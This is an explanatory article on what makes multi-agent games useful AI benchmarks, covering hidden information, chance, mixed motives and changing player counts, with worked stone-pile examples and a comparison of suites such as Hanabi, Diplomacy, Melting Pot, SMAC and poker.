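# What makes a multi-agent game a useful test of AI reasoning: hidden information, chance, mixed motives and changing numbers of players

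## What a game benchmark is and the four properties at issue

A game benchmark is a standard test in which AI agents play a game for a score, so that researchers can compare agents or ways of making them. The game can be a board game, a card game, a video game or a small purpose-built world. Most agents are either reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, or large language models, which read a description of the game and answer with a move. A multi-agent game is one with several players. A benchmark built on such a game has three parts: an environment (the board, the rules and the way the world responds to moves), a set of co-players, and a score.

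Co-players belong on that list because an agent's result depends on them. In *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* (2021), the research group UoE Agents criticized papers that define each agent's goal only as maximizing its own reward. That goal is well defined in a one-player problem because anyone could in principle check whether another policy (a rule for what the agent does in each situation it can observe) would earn more. With several players, that check also requires knowing the other players' policies.

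*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building tests from Melting Pot, a collection of small simulated worlds. Each test scenario pairs a world with a background population, a fixed set of agents that the agents under test (the focal population) have never encountered. The score is the average reward of the focal players alone. Because the background players are fixed, they can be treated mathematically as part of the environment, so an eight-player game with seven fixed players becomes a single-player game for the eighth.

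The score a move earns can depend on the co-player. For example, Ann and Ben share a pile of four stones. They take turns removing one or two stones, Ann goes first, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Ann can guarantee a win by taking one stone, because whether Ben then takes one or two, she can take the rest. If she takes two instead, Ben takes the other two and wins. But if Ben is replaced by a player who tosses a coin to decide whether to take one or two, that player leaves her the last stone half the time, so the same mistake scores 0.5 on average instead of 0.

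A third option is self-play, in which researchers train or test an agent with copies of itself, or with agents that learned alongside it. In the stone game, playing an agent against its copy can't measure skill, because one of the two always wins and the average score over both seats is 0.5 however well or badly the agent plays.

### The formal model

The most general model in common use for such games is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it by these components:

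- a finite set of players, *I*;
- a finite set of states, *S*, and a probability distribution *b*₀ over the state in which the game begins;
- for each player *i*, a set of actions *A*ᵢ and a set of possible observations *O*ᵢ;
- probabilities *P*(*s*′, *o* | *s*, *a*): the chance that, when the players in state *s* take the combined action *a*, the game moves to state *s*′ and the players receive the observations *o*;
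- for each player, a reward function *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*).

At each stage of the game, all players choose an action simultaneously, then each receives a reward and an observation. Each player tries to maximize their total reward.

The stone game fits with a small adjustment. Its state is the number of stones and whose turn it is, and the waiting player needs an action that does nothing. In *PettingZoo*, a paper on their software library of multi-agent environments, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) object to these dummy actions. They also object that when players die or appear, every list of actions and rewards in the code changes length. They prefer a model in which players act one at a time and an extra "environment" player carries out the random events, and they prove that the two models can represent the same games.

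The choice still matters in practice because a benchmark's code resolves "simultaneous" moves in some order. Terry and colleagues looked at an open-source version of Cleanup, a game in which agents must clean a river for apples to grow. One agent's cleaning beam always fired first, so swapping the labels of two agents changed how much of the river was cleaned, a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.

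A policy in a POSG takes in everything the player has observed so far, since the latest observation alone may not be enough to act on. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Ann's policy of leaving three stones and then taking the rest forms an equilibrium with any policy of Ben's, since she wins whatever he does. With two players and exactly opposed payoffs, an equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least a certain expected payoff against any opponent, which makes it a natural standard for comparison. That guarantee no longer holds with more players or other payoffs.

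Researchers can compute equilibria outright only for very small games. With two actions and two possible observations per stage, a player has 8 complete plans for a two-stage game, 128 for three stages, 32,768 for four and over two billion for five. In 2004, Bernstein and colleagues tried a problem of about this size, in which two transmitters share a radio channel and collide if both send at once. Listing every plan exhausted their machine's two gigabytes of memory after three stages. Their own method discards any plan that some mixture of other plans always matches, and it reached four stages while keeping about 1% of the plans. Computers have improved since then, but more slowly than the number of plans grows with each stage, so for any game of interest researchers mostly have to judge an agent by making it play.

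### Four changes to a pile of stones

Each of the four properties over which researchers disagree alters a different entry in the definition.

**Hidden information** changes what players observe. Suppose the pile holds four or five stones, with equal odds, and Ben can see which but Ann cannot. She should take one stone from four and two from five, so she has to guess, and Ben wins whenever she guesses wrong. Her chance of winning falls from certainty to 1/2, and choosing at random does not improve it. She loses half the time because Ben knows the pile and she does not, rather than because the deal is random, since she would win from either pile if she could see it.

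Game theorists call hidden information "imperfect information", and reinforcement learning researchers call it "partial observability". It is also why policies use the whole history. If Ann takes one stone and Ben then takes two, she can infer that the pile began at four. If it had begun at five, Ben would have faced four stones, and a competent player would never take two from four. Bernstein and colleagues include such inferences in their definition of a belief. Each player's belief is a probability distribution over both the state and what the other players plan to do next, so two players in the same game can hold quite different beliefs.

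Incomplete information, despite the similar name, means that the players lack common knowledge of the game's rules or payoffs. If Ann did not know whether the last stone wins or loses, her information would be incomplete, and the gap would matter, since under the reverse rule a pile of four is a certain loss for her against good play. The economist John Harsanyi showed in the late 1960s how to turn incomplete information into imperfect information, by letting chance pick the payoffs at the start and hiding the result from some players. Leibo and colleagues point out that Melting Pot's games have both features, since each player sees only part of the world and nobody tells the agents the rules, which they must discover by playing. A language model that reads the rules in its prompt faces a different test from an agent that has to discover them, even in the same game.

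**Chance** alters the probabilities with which one state follows another, or the distribution over starting states. Return to four stones in plain view, and let each move slip with probability 1/4, so that a player who reaches for one stone takes two, or the reverse. (With one stone left there is nothing to slip to.) Working backwards gives the chance that the player to move wins:

| Stones left | Best move to attempt | Chance that the player to move wins |
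|---|---|---|
| 1 | take one | 1 |
| 2 | take two | 3/4 |
| 3 | take one | 3/16 |
| 4 | take one | 43/64, about 0.67 |

So Ann now loses a third of her games even when she plays perfectly. If she mistakenly tries to take two, she still wins 25 games in 64, about 0.39. Slips have reduced the difference in win rate between the right move and the wrong one from 1 to 0.28, so an examiner needs many more games to detect it.

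Slips also mean that Ann may have to look at the pile before she moves. In the original game, against a Ben who always takes one stone from three, she could decide on "one, then two" beforehand and win without looking. With slips, she may find one stone instead of two on her second turn, and the rules do not let her take two from one. The instruction "take two, or whatever is left" solves this for a pile of four. It fails for a pile of five, where on her second turn she may find three stones and should try to take one, or find two and should try to take both, so she has to look. An open-loop policy replays a fixed list of actions and sees only the time step and its own identity. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a cooperative StarCraft II benchmark, notes that such a policy is all a team needs when the start and the dynamics are both deterministic.

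Whether a game has **mixed motives** depends on its reward functions. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to the same total, so with two players one's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward, and the POSG becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of cooperative teams. In games between these two, called general-sum or mixed-motive, the total varies and the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

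Suppose Ann and Ben each earn two points for every turn either of them plays, and the winner earns one more. Ann can force a win in three turns, which earns her 7 points. If both players take one stone at a time, the game lasts four turns and Ben takes the last stone, but Ann earns 8 points and Ben 9. Ben also prefers the longer game, because taking two stones after Ann's opening would end it a turn sooner and leave him with 6. With two stones left, Ann can take both and earn 7 or take one and earn 8. Neither player gains by changing course, so the longer game is an equilibrium even though Ann loses it. Both players want a long game, which earns them 17 points in total against 13 for the short one, but they still compete for the extra point for winning.

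Self-play is informative in this version of the game, though it is worthless as a test of the original. Copies that play to win average 6.5 points each, while copies that prolong the game average 8.5. An agent that always tries to win will therefore do worse than one that bases its play on the payoffs.

**The number of players** is the size of the set *I*. If Cleo joins the game, moving after Ben, and the rule is again that whoever takes the last stone wins, Ann can no longer win. If she takes one stone, Ben faces three, and whatever he takes, Cleo takes the rest. If she takes two, Ben takes the remaining two. Ann's move decides which of the others wins but makes no difference to her own result, so both of her moves belong to some equilibrium, and she can't choose between them by calculating her own interest. Ben's and Cleo's results now depend on Ann's arbitrary choice as much as on their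 own skill.

### Three ways the number of players can vary

The phrase "varying number of players" can describe quite different kinds of benchmark. Often the number differs between games but stays fixed within each. The card game Hanabi takes two to five players, and Melting Pot's games range from two to sixteen. Formally, each number of players defines a separate POSG, and the agent must do well in several of them. In the stones game, the move that guarantees a win against Ben alone lets Cleo win when she also plays, so an agent may need different moves for different numbers of players.

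Elimination is different because the number of players falls during the game. The rules determine when this happens, for example when a player goes broke or a unit dies. The POSG definition needs no change to cover it. The set *I* stays the same, the state records who is still in, and an eliminated player has only the do-nothing action. Terry and colleagues find this arrangement awkward in code. What matters for the agents is that elimination results from play, so they can foresee it and often bring it about.

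Open joining and leaving is the broadest form of change, since players may arrive as well as depart, possibly without warning. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, studied an agent whose teammates enter and leave without notice, whereas earlier work on cooperating with unfamiliar partners had kept the team size fixed. Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh (2026), in *TANDEM*, set out a model for such teams, the open Dec-POMDP, in which the game draws an active group from a population of players at every step. The function *φ*(*s*′, *o*′, *I*′ | *a*, *s*, *I*) gives the joint probability of the next state *s*′, observations *o*′ and active group *I*′, given the current state *s*, the active group *I* and its actions *a*. A player outside the group neither acts nor observes, and it resumes its earlier history when it returns.

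Changing numbers of players and player elimination are less distinct than they look in the notation. In the firefighting simulation that Saleh Abadi and colleagues use, an agent leaves because its suppressant has run out, never by choice, and a teammate who keeps count could predict this. The population is also fixed in advance, so the model can represent known candidates entering and leaving but not the arrival of an unlisted player.

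Even a small chance that a player will leave can settle a choice that was otherwise arbitrary. Suppose Cleo may leave before her turn, with probability *p*. If Ann takes one stone and Cleo leaves, Ben faces three stones in the two-player game, and Ann wins. If Ann takes two, Ben wins at once whether Cleo stays or not. Taking one therefore wins with probability *p*, and taking two never wins. Ann has no reason to prefer either move if Cleo is certain to stay, but she should take one stone for any *p* above zero.

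Researchers on open systems also use "openness" to describe tasks that appear and disappear and agents whose abilities change, neither of which changes the number of players. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest devoted to open systems. Agents come and go in three of its tracks, two on fighting wildfires and one on defending a computer network. In the fourth, on ride-sharing, passengers appear over time but the set of drivers does not change. Eight teams registered, but only one submitted an entry, and it was for ride-sharing. The contest's latest evidence on agents that come and go is therefore from 2025, when the strongest wildfire entries performed about as well as the best hand-written rule.

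## How Hanabi, Diplomacy, Melting Pot, StarCraft II and other suites compare

The stone-pile example adds one property at a time. Most benchmarks are based on games people already play, so each combines several properties chosen by the game's designer. The simplest way to sort them is by payoffs.

### Games with a shared score

Hanabi is a card game for a team of two to five players, each of whom can see every hand except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, and each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build a stack of each color in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by naming a color or number and pointing out every matching card in one teammate's hand. A hint uses one of the team's eight information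 tokens, and a discard or a finished stack restores one. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit. A team that loses all three scores zero, and otherwise it scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. Many earlier papers let a team that ran out of lives keep its points, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints, too few to tell players both the color and the number of all 25 cards they need to play. Players infer the rest from a teammate's choice of hint. If Ann tells Ben that one of his cards is red while the red stack is empty, he can reason that it is probably a 1 and play it, because she would be unlikely to use a hint on a card he couldn't play.

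The benchmark has two versions. In self-play, one learning process controls every seat. In the ad hoc version, the agent first sees ten games that its new teammates play among themselves, then takes one seat for a single game. In teams of three to five, copies of one unfamiliar agent fill all the other seats, so that the tested agent isn't penalized when its teammates coordinate poorly with each other.

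Overcooked puts two chefs in a small kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted it from a video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each serving earns both of them 20 points, and the score is the total after 400 steps. In Cramped Room, one of five kitchens, the chefs mostly have to avoid bumping into each other, whereas in Forced Coordination neither can serve a soup alone. Both chefs see the whole kitchen, and nothing happens at random. Carroll and colleagues paired their agents with copies of themselves, with people, and with a model that imitates people. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of the data to build a human model that agents could train with. They used the other half to build the model that tested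 the agents.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, argue that the original kitchens mostly test whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar positions, and they changed the rules to make coordination matter. In their version each chef sees only a set distance, and the game draws the recipe at random. Only a chef near a recipe indicator can read it. Starting positions can be random too. Six new layouts come in three pairs:

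- In *grounded coordination*, the chef who knows the recipe can press a button that displays it to the other for a while, at a cost in points.
- In *test-time protocol formation*, there is no button, but both chefs learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a signal as they play.
- In *demo cook*, there is neither a button nor feedback, so the chef who can't see the recipe has to infer it from the ingredients the other puts in the pot.

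The main score is cross-play, the average reward when agents trained separately cook together. Wrong dishes can lose points, so a badly matched pair may finish below zero. Both versions remain in use, so a score "on Overcooked" means little unless the version is given. In November 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reported results on the five original kitchens, while *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) dealt with V2 and its six new layouts.

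StarCraft II is a war game in which one person normally commands a whole army. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) keeps only the battles and gives each unit its own agent. A unit sees to a distance of nine and shoots to a distance of six. The game's hand-written program controls the enemy. Across the 14 scenarios, the agents have at most 27 units, against 30 enemies, and in one scenario two units face 64. A battle ends when one side is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The score is the share of battles won, but during training the team also earns a shared reward for damage and kills. Distant and dead teammates look the same to an agent, so it may not know how many players are left.

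In SMAC, every battle in a scenario starts the same way, and Ellis and colleagues found that agents could win many battles without observing the battlefield. Their SMACv2 randomizes each team's unit types and starting positions, and gives each unit type its true sight and attack ranges, subject to a minimum attack range. For each of the game's three races, it has battles of 5, 10 or 20 units a side, plus 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. A harder option has six agents fight five enemies. At its recommended setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it, even when the enemy is within the other agents' sight range, so the others have to infer what that agent has seen from its behavior.

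### Games with winners and losers

Full StarCraft II is a different test from SMAC, although both use the same game engine. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) presents a version for researchers in which two players each gather resources, construct buildings, raise an army and try to destroy all of the other's buildings. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour. Players typically see only the parts of the map where they have units, so they send scouts to find out what the opponent is doing. The built-in opponent has ten levels, and the top three cheat by taking extra resources or seeing more than a player should.

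In StarCraft II, a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Vinyals and colleagues also provide the game's running score, which counts a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Both players' running scores can rise at once, so this score is not zero-sum. An agent trained on the running score therefore has a different goal from one trained on the result, even though the rules are the same.

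In Texas hold'em, the usual form of poker in AI research, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the table. Players bet after each round of dealing, and anyone who won't match a bet must fold. The last player left, or the one with the best hand, takes the pot, so players can win chips only from each other. Two-player poker is one of the games on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform on which language models play each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 20,000 hands between each pair of models. The models played every deal twice, swapping seats, to reduce the effect of luck. A model's score is the number of big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) it won per 100 hands.

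In their version, unlike in ordinary poker, both models see each other's private cards after each hand, even if one of them folded. Ann therefore learns at once whether Ben was bluffing and can use that for the rest of a 100-hand session. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did this to speed up learning about opponents, but it means that no cards stay hidden after the hand ends.

Six-player poker has the same rules with more seats, and it is still zero-sum. In 2019, the program Pluribus reached expert level in games with human professionals, some with five people and one copy of the program and others with one person and five copies. Researchers who want other table sizes can use *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), whose card games include hold'em for two to ten players, scored in chips per hand.

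*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) is a version of the video game Bomberman. Four players start in the corners of a random 11-by-11 board and lay bombs that explode after ten steps, destroying players and wooden walls. In one version, everyone plays alone and the last survivor wins. In the other, two teams of two compete, and the game ends when both members of a team are dead. Players can be limited to seeing the 5-by-5 area around them, and teammates can be allowed to send each other a message each turn, made of two words from a vocabulary of eight.

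Even a player who sees the whole board in Pommerman lacks some information. Half of the wooden walls hide power-ups, and *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* (2020) notes that players cannot see which power-ups the others have collected. Draws are common. When four copies of the standard scripted agent play each other, each wins about 20% of games, and about a fifth of games have no winner. Competition organizers replay a drawn game, and if the replay is also a draw, they run another on a board that shrinks.

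Werewolf, also on Game Arena, is a deception game for eight players with secret roles: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers. At night the werewolves choose a victim, the seer learns one player's role and the doctor protects someone. By day, the remaining players talk and vote to remove someone. The villagers' side wins by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once the others no longer outnumber them. Since some roles win more often than others, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimate each model's skill in each role, using about 31,000 games. They also instruct models to put their team's victory ahead of their own survival, a choice the rules leave to the player.

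### Games that mix cooperation and competition

Diplomacy has seven players, each with a great power in Europe before the First World War. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers. Players start with three or four centers and the same number of units, and whoever controls 18 centers wins. All units are equally strong, so an army can take an occupied province only with support from another unit, which may belong to another player. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) distinguishes two popular versions. In "no-press", players can signal only through their moves. In "full-press", they can also send private messages, but promises are not binding.

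If nobody in Diplomacy reaches 18 centers, researchers commonly split one point among the players in proportion to the squares of their center counts. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centers would get about 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. The shares always add up to one, so Diplomacy scored this way is formally zero-sum, and *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* treats it as such. But two allies can both gain at the expense of the other five, and *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) emphasizes that nobody can win without allies, so the difficulties of mixed-motive games arise in practice.

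*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the current version of the suite, which has more than 50 worlds and more than 250 test scenarios. A few worlds are purely competitive or purely cooperative, but in most the players' interests partly conflict. A player usually sees an 11-by-11 window, with nine rows in front and one behind.

In one of these worlds, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players gather berries from 348 plants, which start evenly split between red, green and blue. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ times the number of plants of its color, so a field of one color ripens three times as fast as the mixed field. Half the players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the rest get 2 for green and 1 for any other. If everyone eats an equal share, for every 1.33 points a player would earn in the mixed field, an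 all-red field gives 3 to those who prefer green and 6 to those who prefer red. Everyone gains from agreeing on a color, but the two groups prefer different ones, and each player would rather eat while someone else replants. Players can also zap each other, and two hits in quick succession remove a player for 25 steps.

Neural MMO puts 128 agents in one world modeled on online role-playing games. They forage for food and water, fight, learn trades and sell goods on a shared market, on maps that change each round. Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) explain in *Neural MMO 2.0* that earlier versions rewarded survival, and that even the best entrants learned only part of the game because one strategy tended to dominate. The new version scores tasks such as acquiring a full set of equipment. Each competition entrant controls eight agents and tries to complete more tasks than the other 120. The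 agents must handle tasks, maps and opponents they did not meet in training.

### The comparison

The table covers the rules as researchers usually run them.

| Suite | What a player cannot see | Chance | Payoffs | Number of players | Co-players | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | Own cards | Shuffled deck | Common | 2 to 5 | Copies, or unfamiliar teammates | Cards on the stacks, out of 25 |
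| Diplomacy without messages | Others' current orders | None | One winner, but allies necessary | 7; powers drop out | Six other agents or people | Win, or a share based on centers |
| Diplomacy with messages | Others' current orders and private messages | None | One winner, but allies necessary | 7; powers drop out | Six other agents or people | Win, or a share based on centers |
| Melting Pot 2.0 | Anything outside a small window | In many worlds | Mostly mixed | 2 to 16; brief absences in some worlds | Familiar agents and unfamiliar bots | Average reward of the tested agents |
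| StarCraft II, one against one | Map away from own units | Very little | Zero-sum | 2 | Built-in program, other agents or people | Win, tie or loss |
| SMAC | Anything beyond a distance of nine | Very little | Common | 2 to 27; units die | Teammates trained together, against a scripted enemy | Share of battles won |
| SMACv2 | Anything beyond the unit's sight | Random units and positions | Common | 5 to 20; units die | Teammates trained together, against a scripted enemy | Share of battles won |
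| Two-player poker | Opponent's cards | Shuffled deck | Zero-sum | 2 | Another agent or a person | Big blinds per 100 hands |
| Six-player poker | Opponents' cards | Shuffled deck | Zero-sum | 6; players fold | Five other agents or people | Chips per hand |
| Pommerman | Power-ups; optionally most of the board | Random board | Opposed players or teams | 4; players die | Other entrants' agents | Wins |
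| Overcooked V1 | Nothing | None | Common | 2 | Copy, human model or person | Points from soups in 400 steps |
| Overcooked V2 | Distant squares, sometimes the recipe | Random recipe | Common | 2 | Agent trained separately | Points in cross-play |
| Neural MMO 2.0 | Distant parts of the map | New map each round | Mixed | 128; agents die | 120 agents outside the entrant's control | Tasks completed |
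| Werewolf on Game Arena | Other players' roles | Random roles | Two opposed teams | 8; players leave by vote or attack | Other language models | Estimated skill in each role |

SMAC has common payoffs even though it is a battle, because the enemy follows a fixed script and counts as part of the environment. The only players are the units on the agents' side, which win or lose together. The number of players therefore falls when one of these units dies, whereas in full StarCraft II both players carry on after losing a unit.

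The full game of StarCraft II involves very little chance. Vinyals and colleagues describe it as mostly deterministic, with small random variations in weapon speed and the order in which units are updated. Researchers can control both by fixing the random seed.

Diplomacy has hidden information but no dice or cards. Players see the whole board but not the orders that others are writing that turn. Whether this counts as hidden information is partly a matter of convention. *Available games*, the catalogue of the OpenSpiel software library, lists the Prisoner's Dilemma as a game of perfect information even though both players choose at once, but lists Oshi-Zumo, a game of simultaneous bids, as one of imperfect information. Secret orders matter because predictable moves are easy to counter, so the best policy may have to be random. But each set of orders becomes public as soon as it takes effect.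 In the version with messages, a deal between two players can stay hidden from the other five for years of game time.

The players column combines team size with elimination, which lasts longer in some games than in others. A player who folds in poker returns for the next hand, while an agent killed in SMAC is out until the next battle.

### How other comparisons classify them

Reddi and colleagues compare BluffJAX with ten other suites in a table. Its columns cover whether each suite runs on graphics processors, whether the number of agents can vary, whether payoffs are adversarial or cooperative, and whether information is perfect or imperfect. It has no column for chance. Melting Pot is marked "both" for payoffs, which could mean that some of its games are zero-sum and others common-payoff, or that it has mixed motives within a single game. It is also marked "both" for information, although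 Agapiou and colleagues state that players see only part of the world in all of its games.

The table includes a column on speed because reinforcement learning needs so much play. One of the Hanabi agents that Bard and colleagues tested trained for 20 billion steps. Simulating that many steps would take about 17 minutes in the slowest BluffJAX game, which runs at roughly 20 million steps a second on one graphics card, and 77 days in Neural MMO, which runs at 3,000 steps a second on one processor core.

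BluffJAX has ten games, all with hidden information and chance. Six are forms of poker. The others are Goofspiel (a bidding game), Bluff, Werewolf for six players, and Kemps, in which teams of two collect matching cards and must signal to each other without the other teams noticing. The suite's most useful addition is its range of player numbers, since four of the poker games take two to ten players and Kemps takes four, six or eight. It does not add mixed motives, because its games set players or teams against each other.

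Another list, *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, labels Neural MMO competitive, meaning that one agent's gain is another's loss. That is true when agents fight over food, but not when they make a trade that benefits both. A single label for a whole game tends to hide such differences.

### Missing combinations

If each of the four properties is either present or absent, there are sixteen combinations. The table's fourteen rows cover eight of them if the number of players counts as changing only when players can drop out during play, Diplomacy counts as having mixed motives, and the tiny random effects in full StarCraft II and SMAC don't count as chance.

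| Properties present | Example |
|---|---|
| None | Overcooked V1 |
| Hidden information | StarCraft II, one against one |
| Hidden information, chance | Hanabi |
| Hidden information, drop-outs | SMAC |
| Hidden information, chance, drop-outs | SMACv2 |
| Hidden information, chance, mixed motives | Coins, a two-player world in Melting Pot |
| Hidden information, mixed motives, drop-outs | Diplomacy |
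| All four | Neural MMO 2.0 |

In Coins, a player earns a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses two points. If Diplomacy were classed as zero-sum, there would be no example of the combination of features it now represents.

Seven of the eight missing combinations lack hidden information. None of these suites has a game with chance, mixed motives or drop-outs in which players can see everything, so none can measure how hard for an agent each of those three features is on its own. The eighth combination has hidden information and mixed motives but no chance or drop-outs.

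Smaller games in OpenSpiel fill some of the gaps. Backgammon has dice but no hidden information. The Prisoner's Dilemma has mixed motives and no chance, and it has no hidden information if simultaneous choices don't count. Sheriff, a two-player bargaining game, has hidden information and mixed motives but no chance. Pathfinding, in which up to ten agents head for their own destinations and chance settles collisions, may combine chance and mixed motives without hidden information. The remaining gaps are the four combinations in which players drop out and nothing is hidden. OpenSpiel's catalogue doesn't record whether players can drop out, so none of its games is an obvious choice for these.

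Researchers can sometimes make the missing comparison themselves. Moving from Overcooked V1 to V2 normally adds both hidden information and chance, so a fall in score could come from either or both. But V2 lets researchers set how far the chefs see and which recipes can appear, so they could test hidden information alone by allowing only one recipe, or chance alone by letting both chefs see everything.

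The largest gap is that no suite in the table lets new players join a game after it starts. Melting Pot comes closest, since players zapped by others return after 25 steps. Agents come and go in parts of the MOASEI competition and in the firefighting simulation of Saleh Abadi and colleagues, but that simulation treats them as a team with one shared reward. None of these suites has a game in which strangers with their own interests join midway, as new firms do in a market.

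## Four views of what makes a game a good test

The suites differ partly because their designers disagree about what a test is for. The papers that propose or criticize them make four main arguments. Some researchers argue that a good test combines many difficulties, and others that it needs a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the opponent. Some want agents to face unfamiliar players, and others want proof that an agent fails if it ignores the property under test. Many researchers accept more than one of these views.

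### Games that combine many difficulties

Outside games, people often have to cope with missing information, bad luck, unreliable allies and new rivals at the same time. An agent that can handle each of these separately may still fail when they occur together, because one can make another worse. For example, it is harder to judge whether an ally has broken a promise if you can't see what the ally did.

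Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose Freeciv for *CivRealm* because it resembles human society. In this open-source strategy game in the style of Civilization, players lead civilizations from the Bronze Age to the Space Age. They argue that most interactive environments emphasize learning from experience at the expense of reasoning about new situations. In Freeciv, new technology keeps adding buildings and units, and by their estimate the number of possible actions can grow from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶⁶ during a game. Researchers can also randomize the map and rewrite the rules, which makes memorized play less useful. People learn to play reasonably well in about 23 hours, or at most four full games, so an agent that needs vast amounts of practice lacks some ability that people have.

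BIGAI's *Full-Game Characteristics*, a page of documentation from the laboratory behind CivRealm, gives a short rationale for each of the four properties:

- **Hidden information:** players usually know only what their own units and cities have discovered, though they can gain another player's view through diplomacy.
- **Chance:** random events and crises can ruin a plan, so players have to adapt.
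- **Mixed motives:** players are free to form alliances or go to war, so they have to consider both.
- **Changing numbers of players:** a revolt can create a new civilization, which the built-in program controls, and a conquest can remove one. Either can greatly change the situations and choices that the others face.

In CivRealm, a revolt can create a new rival partway through a game, which doesn't happen in any of the suites compared earlier. But CivRealm is not the only environment with all four properties. Qi and colleagues compare it with eleven others, and their table lists Melting Pot as having all four. According to the table, Melting Pot lacks a changing set of actions, explicit communication between players, and an interface for language models.

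Designers of complex tests often start from a commercial game, and Vinyals and colleagues give several reasons for choosing StarCraft II. Other people made the game difficult and interesting for human players, so researchers can't tune the problem to suit their algorithms. It also has a clear result, runs the same way in every laboratory, and has many skilled players to compare an agent with. Vinyals and colleagues also wanted a test that was beyond the methods of 2017 in several ways. For example, a player chooses among roughly 100 million possible actions, and an early decision about which units to build may not matter until the armies meet thousands of steps later.

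Resnick and colleagues argued in 2018 that research had concentrated too much on two-player zero-sum games such as Go and chess, partly for lack of suitable alternatives, and they offered Pommerman as one. Much of the theory of two-player games doesn't apply to its four-player version, and they count this as a reason to use it. They also wanted a game that researchers would adopt, so they rated sixteen games from 1 to 5 on how intuitive they are, how fun they are, and how easily they fit into a research setup. Pommerman scored 5, 4 and 5, the same total as the bluffing card game Coup. Civilization scored 2, 3 and 1. CivRealm's programming interfaces, which arrived six years later, make Civilization easier to use in research but no more intuitive.

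On this view, a bad benchmark is a small task that one research group invents for one paper, a game its designers have tuned to their own method, or a world so static that agents can memorize it. Resnick and colleagues add that the learning problem shouldn't be too hard for current methods, which is in some tension with Vinyals and colleagues, who want tests beyond those methods.

Supporters of complex games also concede that a score in the full game is hard to interpret. Vinyals and colleagues supply seven mini-games "to investigate elements of the game in isolation", such as moving a single soldier to a beacon. Qi and colleagues supply ten types of mini-game, with 10,000 variations of each, covering development, battle and diplomacy. An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the other players. In Pommerman, laying a bomb is strongly correlated with losing, so an agent may learn never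 to lay one, even though it needs bombs to win. Resnick and colleagues accept that researchers have to solve this problem before they can learn anything from the game about play among several agents. An agent's opponents may also be weak. Vinyals and colleagues describe the strategies of StarCraft II's built-in program as narrow and easy to exploit.

### Games with a fixed yardstick

Researchers on poker and other two-player zero-sum games want to know how good an agent is, whoever it happens to play. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, the paper on the software library of that name, set out the standard measure. Start with one policy for each player, and ask how much each player could gain by switching to a best reply while the others stay as they are. The sum of these gains is called NashConv, and it is zero exactly when the policies form an equilibrium. For two players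 whose payoffs always add up to a constant *k*, half of that sum is the exploitability:

Exploitability(*π*) = [*u*₁(*b*₁, *π*₂) + *u*₂(*π*₁, *b*₂) − *k*] / 2

Here *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s average payoff, *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the two policies, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the best replies to them.

Suppose Ann and Ben play rock-paper-scissors for one point a game, and each plays rock half the time, paper a quarter and scissors a quarter. If Ben knew this, he would always play paper. He would win half the games and lose a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. Ann could gain the same by always playing paper, so the exploitability is (0.25 + 0.25 − 0) / 2 = 0.25. If both players chose all three moves equally often, it would be zero. The calculation assumes that each player faces the most damaging opponent, whoever they actually play.

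In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium policies guarantee a certain payoff, and Bard and colleagues point out that they are also interchangeable. If Ann plays her part of one equilibrium and Ben plays his part of another, neither loses anything. Two laboratories can therefore find different equilibria and both have a good agent. The game that Bard and colleagues propose lacks this property, as does the case of two drivers who meet on a narrow road. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but if the drivers follow different equilibria, they crash.

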